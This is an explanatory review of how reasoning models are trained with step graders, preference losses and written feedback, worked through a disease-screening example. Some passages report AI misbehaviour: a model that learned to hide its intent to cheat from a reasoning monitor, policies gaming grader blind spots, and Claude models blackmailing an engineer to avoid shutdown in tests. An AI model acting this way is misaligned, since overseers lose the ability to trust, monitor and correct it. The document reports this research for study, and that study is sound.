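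General language models can also grade steps without special training. On ProcessBench, published by Zheng and colleagues in late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9, GPT-4o reached 61.9, and the best specialised grader reached 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini probably did better because it could reason at length before deciding, whereas the specialised graders gave an immediate score. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a specialised grader to write an analysis before it judges each step, but its training labels still come from final answers.

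Research in 2026 has not removed the need for good labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over an ordinary step-trained grader on ProcessBench, but the best overall result in its comparison came from a model trained with additional large-scale step labels. A grader trained on automatically guessed labels did very poorly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which uses no step labels. PRIME trains a reward model on right and wrong outcomes, uses it to derive a reward for each part of the response, and keeps updating it on the policy's new responses. These rewards are more fine-grained, but they still depend on whether the final answer is right, so C's shortcut would earn them.

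### Judging unfinished reasoning

People's step labels can mix validity and prospects as well. The annotators of Uesato and colleagues had to mark a step if it was incorrect, but also if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that prospects are central to how people judge unfinished reasoning. On their account, a judge imagines how the response will continue and compares it with what a better response could have done at the same point. The quantity that matters is the regret:

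regret = value of continuing in the best way − value expected after this step

A judge might compare two unfinished responses to the screening question. The first has counted 90 true positives and 891 false positives, and the model that wrote it reaches the right answer from there 60% of the time. The second has stated only that the test detects 90% of cases, and the model that wrote it reaches the right answer from there 5% of the time. If the best possible continuation always succeeds and we leave out the KL penalty, the regrets are 0.40 and 0.95. A judge who compares regrets prefers the first response, but a judge who labels only validity would treat them the same, because every statement so far in both is true.

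Kim and colleagues turn this into a training method called RePO. It takes DPO's score for a response and subtracts a term for how far the model that wrote the response is expected to depart from the ideal policy later on. They trained on about 69,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 80.5% on GSM8K with RePO, compared with 77.3% with DPO and 79.7% with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

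A 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.4% on MATH when trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, 65.5% with RePO and 56.7% with DPO. Another table in the same paper gives DPO's score as 63.7%, which would cut RePO's lead over DPO from 9 points to 2. The preference pairs came from an automatic check of complete solutions, so the experiments are evidence about a training loss but don't test the claim about human judgement, which rests on earlier work in psychology.

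If the claim is right, the wording of the judge's instructions matters. A judge asked whether a response is "on the right track" may approve a vague step because a good continuation comes to mind. Asking whether the step follows from what came before would give the developer a less noisy label for correcting invalid reasoning.

### The case against step labels

The first difficulty is that labelling takes expert time. ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated until the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. The first three experts had agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained. The discarded solutions may well be the hardest ones, so reported accuracy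 probably overstates how well the graders perform. *SCAN* (2025) notes that generating labels automatically by continuation avoids the human work but takes a lot of computation and produces considerable noise.

The boundaries between steps are also unclear. Models often separate steps with blank lines, but some put one after every equation and others after a whole argument. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the boundaries before anyone graded the solutions. Wu and colleagues found that annotators rarely marked exactly the same span of text as faulty, though they agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained the error. Steps and errors are easier to mark in mathematics than in, for example, advice to someone with a positive test. If the advice neglects the base rate, the error may be an omission, with no single wrong sentence to mark.

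Training can make a policy produce more of the errors that its grader misses. Suppose the grader in the reweighting example recognises C's shortcut in half the ways the policy phrases it and gives the other half full marks. B then ends up with 33% of the probability, and the phrasings that the grader misses get 66%. Even if the grader misses a tenth of the phrasings, those end up with 27%. A grader that is 90% accurate on the policy's original responses can therefore be much less accurate on what the policy writes after training.

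A policy can also exploit the way step scores combine. If every valid step earns a fixed bonus, the policy can collect more of it by adding true but useless steps. Lightman and colleagues saw a related problem early in their data collection. Labellers graded several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a random candidate rated positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made little progress. Wu and colleagues found that removing the grader for irrelevance raised the average length of responses from about 102 to 179, with much of the text copied from the supplied passages.

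More worryingly, the policy may learn to write acceptable steps without changing what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI penalised a model for written thoughts that revealed cheating on programming tasks. With strong optimization, the model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Cheating isn't the same as a base-rate error, but the experiment shows why a developer shouldn't use the grader that supplied the reward as the final test.

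*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was right. They also expected that the model being trained would exploit a learned grader and that the grader would need repeated retraining. They still considered such graders useful for ranking responses, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. This is one company's experience, and it is weak evidence about whether grading steps can correct a narrow fault that a developer can describe exactly.

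### When checking answers may be enough

Some recent theoretical results suggest that step labels may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes need not be fundamentally harder than learning from steps. If the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, the extra data needed grow only polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially, even though many combinations of steps could explain a single bad result.

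The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps, so a bad step always lowers the total and the only problem is finding it. Response C violates this assumption, because its invalid step doesn't lower the reward when the program checks only the answer. The theorem is a good reply to the claim that outcome labels are too vague, but not to the objection that they can reward the wrong thing.

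There is also direct evidence that rewarding right answers can improve the reasoning behind them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues modified pass@k to count an attempt only if a language-model grader judged both the answer and the reasoning right. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of its starting model on recent competition problems even with many attempts, whereas the starting model had been catching up under ordinary pass@k. The result depends on the grader, which may miss subtle errors. Uesato and colleagues had found slightly more invalid reasoning when they added rewards for right answers to training on human-written solutions (12.1% against 11.4%), but that difference was well within the noise.

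Xumeng Wen and colleagues also explain that answer rewards should favour valid reasoning on average if it leads to a right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. The original screening question doesn't meet this condition, because B and C both reach the right answer every time. The developer can restore the condition by varying the training problems as well as the test.

Suppose the policy trains on four equally common versions of the problem, in which the disease affects 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of people, and uses the same mix of methods on each. Method B gives the right answer on all four, method C only on the first, and method A on none. With 2 points for a right answer, B averages 2 points, C 0.5 and A 0. At β = 0.5, ideal training takes B to 49%, C to 10% and A to 41%, so B becomes five times as common as C without anyone labelling a step. Halving β raises B to about 98%. That is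 a reasonable choice here because a program can compute every answer exactly, which leaves the policy little to exploit.

For numerical base-rate problems, varying the questions and checking the answers is therefore probably a better first remedy than labeling steps. The policy could still treat versions of a question differently, for instance by keeping the shortcut for rare diseases, but grading the steps in a sample of right answers would catch that. The method fails when the question has no computable answer, as when someone with a positive test result asks only whether to worry, so a person or a model still has to read the reasoning in those cases.

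## Telling the model what was wrong

A judge who reads response A closely and rejects it usually knows what is wrong with it, but a comparison doesn't record the reason. The judge could instead write "you ignored how rare the disease is", and the developer could train the model on that comment. Researchers call such comments language feedback.

### What the sentence adds

Unlike the label "B over A", the sentence identifies the kind of error (overlooking a relevant consideration) and how to fix it (take into account how rare the disease is). It only implies where the error occurs, because no single line contains the omission. A more exact judge might write that the mistake occurs in the step from the 90% detection rate straight to the answer.

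Comments vary in whether they identify the faulty step and give the right method. "9% is how often healthy people test positive, which isn't what the question asks" identifies the faulty step in response C but doesn't give the right method. "The answer should be about 9%" does neither, and response C already gives that answer.

By the earlier estimate, a judge who is right 73% of the time needs at least 21 comparisons to single out one fault among ten. One sentence can identify the fault if the judge has diagnosed it correctly. The same sentence applies to fraud alarms and drug tests, although training on it may not generalize to them.

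The hard part is turning a comment into a change in the model's parameters. An ordinary reward model takes a response as input, but not a comment on it. The method described earlier, which attaches reasons to comparisons, uses the comment only to restrict what the reward model can learn from a label. Other methods use the comment to change the policy directly or to train a better grader.

### Revising and imitating

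The simplest method is to show the model its failed response and the comment, and ask it to try again. If the new response passes a check, the developer fine-tunes the model on it as an answer to the original question. The comment stays out of the training example, because users won't supply it later.

Telling the model what was wrong helps most when valid reasoning is rare. A policy that writes responses like B 2% of the time needs about 50,000 attempts to produce 1,000 valid ones. If a comment on the error raises the rate to 50%, the policy needs about 2,000 attempts. Someone still has to distinguish responses like B from responses like C among the revisions.

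In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the successful solutions it wrote after seeing feedback. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, slightly higher than the 41.2% from GRPO with a reward for passing automatic tests. Its average score on unrelated tasks fell from 43.5% to 41.4%, a slightly larger drop than under GRPO.

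Imitation doesn't directly lower the probability of the original mistake. A developer could pair the original response with its revision and train on the pair with DPO, but the two would often be similar enough to risk the likelihood displacement described earlier.

### Self-distillation step by step

Hübotter and colleagues propose self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which skips the revision. As in ordinary distillation, a student learns to match a teacher's predictions, but both are the same model, and only the teacher has feedback in its prompt.

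As in GRPO, the policy writes several responses to a question, and a program runs or checks them. The feedback on a failed response can be an error message, a successful response from the same group, or both. The software adds this feedback to the prompt and has the model recompute the probability of each token in the original response. The model writes nothing new at this stage, so the extra computation is small. Training then moves the probabilities without feedback towards the probabilities with it, by minimizing

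loss = sum over tokens of KL(π(· | question, preceding text) ‖ π(· | question, feedback, preceding text))

The dot stands for every possible next token. The algorithm holds the second distribution fixed during the update because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

The gradient has the same form as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that each possible next token gets its own advantage:

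advantage = ln [π(token | question, feedback, preceding text) / π(token | question, preceding text)]

Suppose response A begins "The test detects 90% of cases". The policy continues with "so" 90% of the time, which leads to the wrong answer, and with "but" 10% of the time, which leads to a mention of the healthy people who test positive. With the judge's sentence in the prompt, the probability of "so" falls to 20% and that of "but" rises to 80%. The advantage of "so" is therefore ln(0.20/0.90), or −1.50, and that of "but" is ln(0.80/0.10), or +2.08. The words about the detection rate are true and about as likely with the feedback as without it, so their advantages are close to zero.

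GRPO would penalize all of these tokens equally and give no direct credit to "but", which the response doesn't contain. SDPO can raise the probability of a continuation the policy didn't sample, as long as the model assigns it a higher probability with the feedback in its context.

An example from Hübotter and colleagues shows the same effect in code. Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its answer ended the range at n + 1. After the comment "Don't include n", the model's probabilities changed mainly at the end of the range, although the comment contained no corrected code.

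The teacher must change more slowly than the student. When they shared the same parameters throughout, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. The best accuracy was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its starting parameters and about 50% with one that followed the student slowly.

### Results against a right-or-wrong reward

On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. GRPO was trained with a verifiable reward, so the result doesn't show how SDPO compares with training on human preferences. SDPO's feedback came from running the programs and from the model's own successful solutions, not from people.

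Both the content of the feedback and the use of a separate advantage for each token seem to have helped. When the researchers gave every token in a response the same averaged advantage, SDPO did worse than with separate values but still better than GRPO. Error messages were most useful when combined with successful solutions. After 60 training steps, error messages alone gave 39.9%, successful solutions alone gave 42.6%, and the combination gave 48.3%.

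The researchers also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, with no written feedback. Instead, they used a successful response from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. They report an average accuracy of 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, though their results table averages 70.0% and 66.8%. The largest gain was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO scored 56.7%. SDPO scored lower than GRPO in biology with both models (56.8% against 59.9%, and 52.8% against 55.8%) and in tool use with Olmo3 (62.1% against 65.0%).

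This version would be a poor choice for the original screening question. Four in five of the policy's right answers are copies of response C, so the example shown to the teacher would usually contain the shortcut, and SDPO would reinforce it token by token.

SDPO also depends on how well the model uses the feedback it reads. If reading "you ignored how rare the disease is" doesn't change the model's probability of writing "so" or any other token, every advantage is zero and the comment has no effect. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin on the bigger Qwen3 models and a slight one on the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in some of GRPO's advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

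Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, feedback can help a model learn before it first succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model separately on each of nine very hard programming problems. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for a continuing conversation with the same kind of feedback. On most of these problems, the model at first failed every time it retried with feedback in its prompt, so the feedback helped before it was enough to produce a right answer. The sample is small, though, and excludes problems that no method could solve.

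### Whether the gains carry over

The LiveCodeBench result is weaker evidence of better reasoning than it looks. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that SDPO trained on the same problems that later tested it. Hübotter and colleagues had hidden half of each problem's test cases during training, but not the problems themselves. Adhinarta and colleagues put half the problems aside and trained on the rest. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed by this many percentage points:

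| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO got better at the problems it trained on, and its solutions mostly passed the hidden test cases too. It was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, where the original comparison stopped, but on both Qwen models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps, even on the training problems.

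The science results had come from separate test questions in the same subject as the training. In the new runs with Qwen3-8B, SDPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy in the subject they trained on (66.1% and 67.0% on average, including tool use). Training on any one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other areas by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly. A model corrected for base-rate neglect could similarly answer the screening question properly but get worse at fraud alarms.

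These experiments used four runs per method, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. They covered two model families and two versions of self-distillation. The feedback was again error messages and solutions, so the results don't show what would happen if a judge wrote a sentence about the reasoning instead.

*DemoPSD* (2026) describes how a student can pick up cues that depend on the teacher's extra information, such as a solution in the prompt, instead of a method the student can use alone. If the prompt contains "about 9%", the teacher will favour that number whether or not the preceding steps support it. The comment "you ignored how rare the disease is" reveals less, so it may be safer feedback than the answer.

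Shorter reasoning may be another cause. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's and contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Hübotter and colleagues regard this as more efficient reasoning. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can substantially harm reasoning, even when the model trains on correct solutions. A teacher that has seen the answer has little need to express uncertainty, but the student may still need to check its work.

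### When copying a better teacher makes the student worse

The loss itself can also make the student worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that an update towards a teacher with a higher average reward can lower the student's reward.

Suppose response B, which reaches the right answer by valid reasoning, is worth 1, response C, which takes a shortcut, is worth 0.5 for its answer, and response A is worth 0. The student now writes B 10% of the time, C 50% and A 40%. A judge comments that 9% is the false-positive rate, not the answer. The teacher is the same model with that comment in its prompt. It almost stops writing C, but it writes A nearly as often as B. Its average value is 0.51, compared with 0.35 for the student.

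If we treat each response as a single choice, the effect of one small, idealized update is easy to calculate. The last two columns give each response's change in probability for every point that C loses:

| Response | Value | Student | Teacher | SDPO's loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, valid method | 1 | 10% | 50% | +0.32 | +0.83 |
| C, shortcut | 0.5 | 50% | 2% | −1 | −1 |
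| A, wrong answer | 0 | 40% | 48% | +0.68 | +0.17 |

Under SDPO's loss, two-thirds of the probability that C loses goes to the wrong answer, and the average value falls. The update depends on the logarithm of the ratio between student and teacher. The teacher writes C so rarely that this ratio dominates, and the lost probability goes mostly to A because the student already wrote A more often than B. The alternative loss is

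−sum over tokens of π_teacher(token) × ln π_student(token)

It moves the student's probabilities in a straight line towards the teacher's, so the average value rises whenever the teacher is better.

The proposed method, DistIL, uses this cross-entropy loss at each point of the student's own response. It is based on DAgger, an older method in which an expert shows the right action in situations the learner reached by itself. DistIL also attributes part of any later disagreement with the teacher to earlier tokens, such as "so" in response A. The loss needs only examples of what the teacher would write next, not the teacher's probabilities, so a person could in principle be the teacher.

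On the four science subjects, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench it reached 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. That test followed SDPO's set-up, so the objection about reusing problems applies to it too. Another experiment used 738 mathematics problems chosen for their extreme difficulty and gave the teacher a written solution to each. GRPO learned nothing because none of its attempts succeeded. On separate competition problems, DistIL beat the other methods in most tests. In one of them, it led by 3.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B. Those results are more relevant to generalization, but the feedback was a full solution, which contains much more information than a comment.

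### Training a model to use corrections

All these methods assume that the model improves when it reads feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. A student model attempted hard problems, and a teacher model with access to the solution commented on each failure without revealing the answer. Many problems remained unsolved after several rounds of comments. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

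The researchers then trained models on such conversations. The student got a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. The teacher could be a copy of the same model, because its advantage came from seeing the solution. In the initial tests, an automatic check flagged only 0.3% of the teacher's comments for giving the answer away.

Training on mathematics conversations made Gemma 3 12B better at using comments on programming problems, whereas ordinary training on single answers hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics test. After a comment, trained models were more likely to change their first answer, which untrained models tended to repeat.

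A developer could use this training to prepare a model for self-distillation, which works badly on models that can't use feedback, though Klissarov and colleagues didn't try combining the two. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a student that responds to the judge's sentence by switching from response A to response C would get the full reward. The model also learns to respond to comments, so a user who can't write the right comment benefits only if the first answer improves or the model can criticize itself. To encourage self-criticism, the researchers also trained the model to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution.

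### Training a grader on written feedback

Comments can also improve the reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks where an expert can judge quality but has time for only a few responses. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each response before scoring it.

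The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the smaller model to write assessments and scores like the expert's, then used this grader's scores to train the policy. Every few hundred steps, they collected new assessments of the policy's latest responses and updated the grader. They compared the policy's improvement with the improvement from training entirely on the expert's own scores, which took around 100,000 scores.

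For the stories, the grader trained on written feedback recovered about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it with three times fewer. For the experiment plans, it recovered all of the improvement with ten times fewer assessments. A variant of the story grader, trained on the expert's comments without any scores, still recovered about 80%.

A grader trained only on the expert's scores did much worse. The policy over-optimized it within 200 steps after every update, even though the grader had several times as much data as the smallest successful version. Some of the other graders' robustness may have come from extra reasoning rather than from the information in the feedback, because they wrote an assessment before scoring, while the score-only grader had to give a number immediately.

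Ye and Benton measured how long a grader stayed useful while a policy trained against it, whereas the HelpSteer2 experiment measured accuracy on fixed pairs of responses. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, since training on judges' written justifications made the HelpSteer2 reward model slightly less accurate. Ye and Benton also saw that training against some graders made the policy worse even though those graders' scores correlated with the expert's. A developer choosing between labels and comments should test the grader on what the policy writes later in training.

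The study used a language model in place of the expert, tested only two tasks, and ran each method only once or twice. It doesn't estimate the cost of human feedback. For the stories, even the successful version that used the least feedback began with 3,000 assessments, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. Neither task involved correcting a known reasoning error, which might take far fewer comments.

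Comments can also go into a rubric. In one version, the expert model compared ten of its own assessments with the grader's and used them to write grading instructions. For the stories, this recovered up to 35% of the improvement with about one-fiftieth as many assessments as direct training. Later revisions of the rubric added little. For the experiment plans, the rubric did no better than the grader's original instructions. A rubric should work better when the fault is narrow, although no one tested that here. The question "Does the response take into account how many healthy people test positive?" leaves less to interpretation than a standard for good fiction.

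### Judgements with no answer to check

Suppose someone who has tested positive for a disease asks a model whether to tell their partner before a second test. No program can check the reply, so a judge has to compare replies. The judge may prefer the one that recommends telling the partner, but the label doesn't show why. If the reason is that the disease is infectious, the advice should change for a disease that isn't. If the reason is that partners shouldn't keep secrets, the advice should stay the same. The developer can learn from a written reason how the verdict should change with the facts.

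Written principles state such reasons in advance. Ye and Benton cite Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and language models use it to produce training examples and preference labels. In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was replacing its principles for Claude with a new constitution meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

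*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on the difference this makes. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well.

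They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but it explained its decision in ethical terms more often. The rate fell to about 3%. Because the assistant behaved well in both datasets, the explanations are the most likely cause of the difference, although the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways.

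An even smaller dataset worked as well and was less like the tests. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice. Claude drafted each reply, compared it with the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. This is the revise-and-imitate method with a written principle in place of a judge's comment. Bad behaviour fell to about 1% with the rewriting step and was 19% without it. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader behavioural assessment, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass these tests.

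Anthropic has also tried teaching the principles before any examples of behaviour. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that act well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Model spec midtraining, a related Anthropic method, first trains the model on documents that explain what the principles require and why. It does this because examples alone, like a preference for B over A, can leave the intended general rule unclear.

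This evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of the methods work and can't rule out failures their tests miss. They measured the models' behavior but didn't check whether each step of an ethical argument was sound. Writing a principle down also doesn't settle whether it is right. People who disagree about secrets between partners will want different constitutions, though having the principles in writing at least lets them see what they disagree about.

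### Wrong, ignored and costly feedback

Someone who believes response A might tell the model that B should have used the 90% detection rate. A wrong label makes the whole response less likely, but in self-distillation this comment would act mainly on the step that made B valid, so it could do more harm. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not learn from misleading feedback. When the question has a known answer, checking the revised responses can catch such a comment, but it would miss one that leads to response C.

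The model may also improve for reasons unrelated to the comment. Adhinarta and colleagues found this in on-policy self-distillation, a method related to SDPO in which the teacher is given a reference solution. Qwen3-8B's average score on three mathematics competitions rose from 63.1% to 65.0% after training with the right solution, 65.1% with a solution to a different problem, and 65.3% with none. The content of the solution evidently didn't matter. A developer can run the same control by shuffling the judges' comments among the questions. If the model improves as much with the shuffled comments, the judges' explanations weren't responsible for the improvement.

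A comment takes longer to write than a label, but it can reduce the total time needed to find and correct a fault. If a comparison takes one minute and a comment five, the judge who is right 73% of the time needs at least 21 minutes of comparisons to identify which of ten possible faults is present, but only five minutes to name it in a comment. Comments save this time only if the judge can name the fault correctly. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) notes that locating an error can itself be a reasoning problem. A judge may sense that response C is wrong well before being able to say where, and in that case an honest preference is better than an invented explanation.

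Finally, the model may learn to repeat the explanation without applying it. After training on comments about rare diseases, it might write "taking into account how rare the disease is, the probability is about 90%". Kutasov and colleagues recognized a similar risk with the constitution, which a model could recite without following. They found that models that recalled it better also behaved better in the blackmail test, which is some evidence against mere recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. In the screening problem, the earlier test with varied disease rates would reveal mere repetition, because the phrase would have become common without the answers improving.
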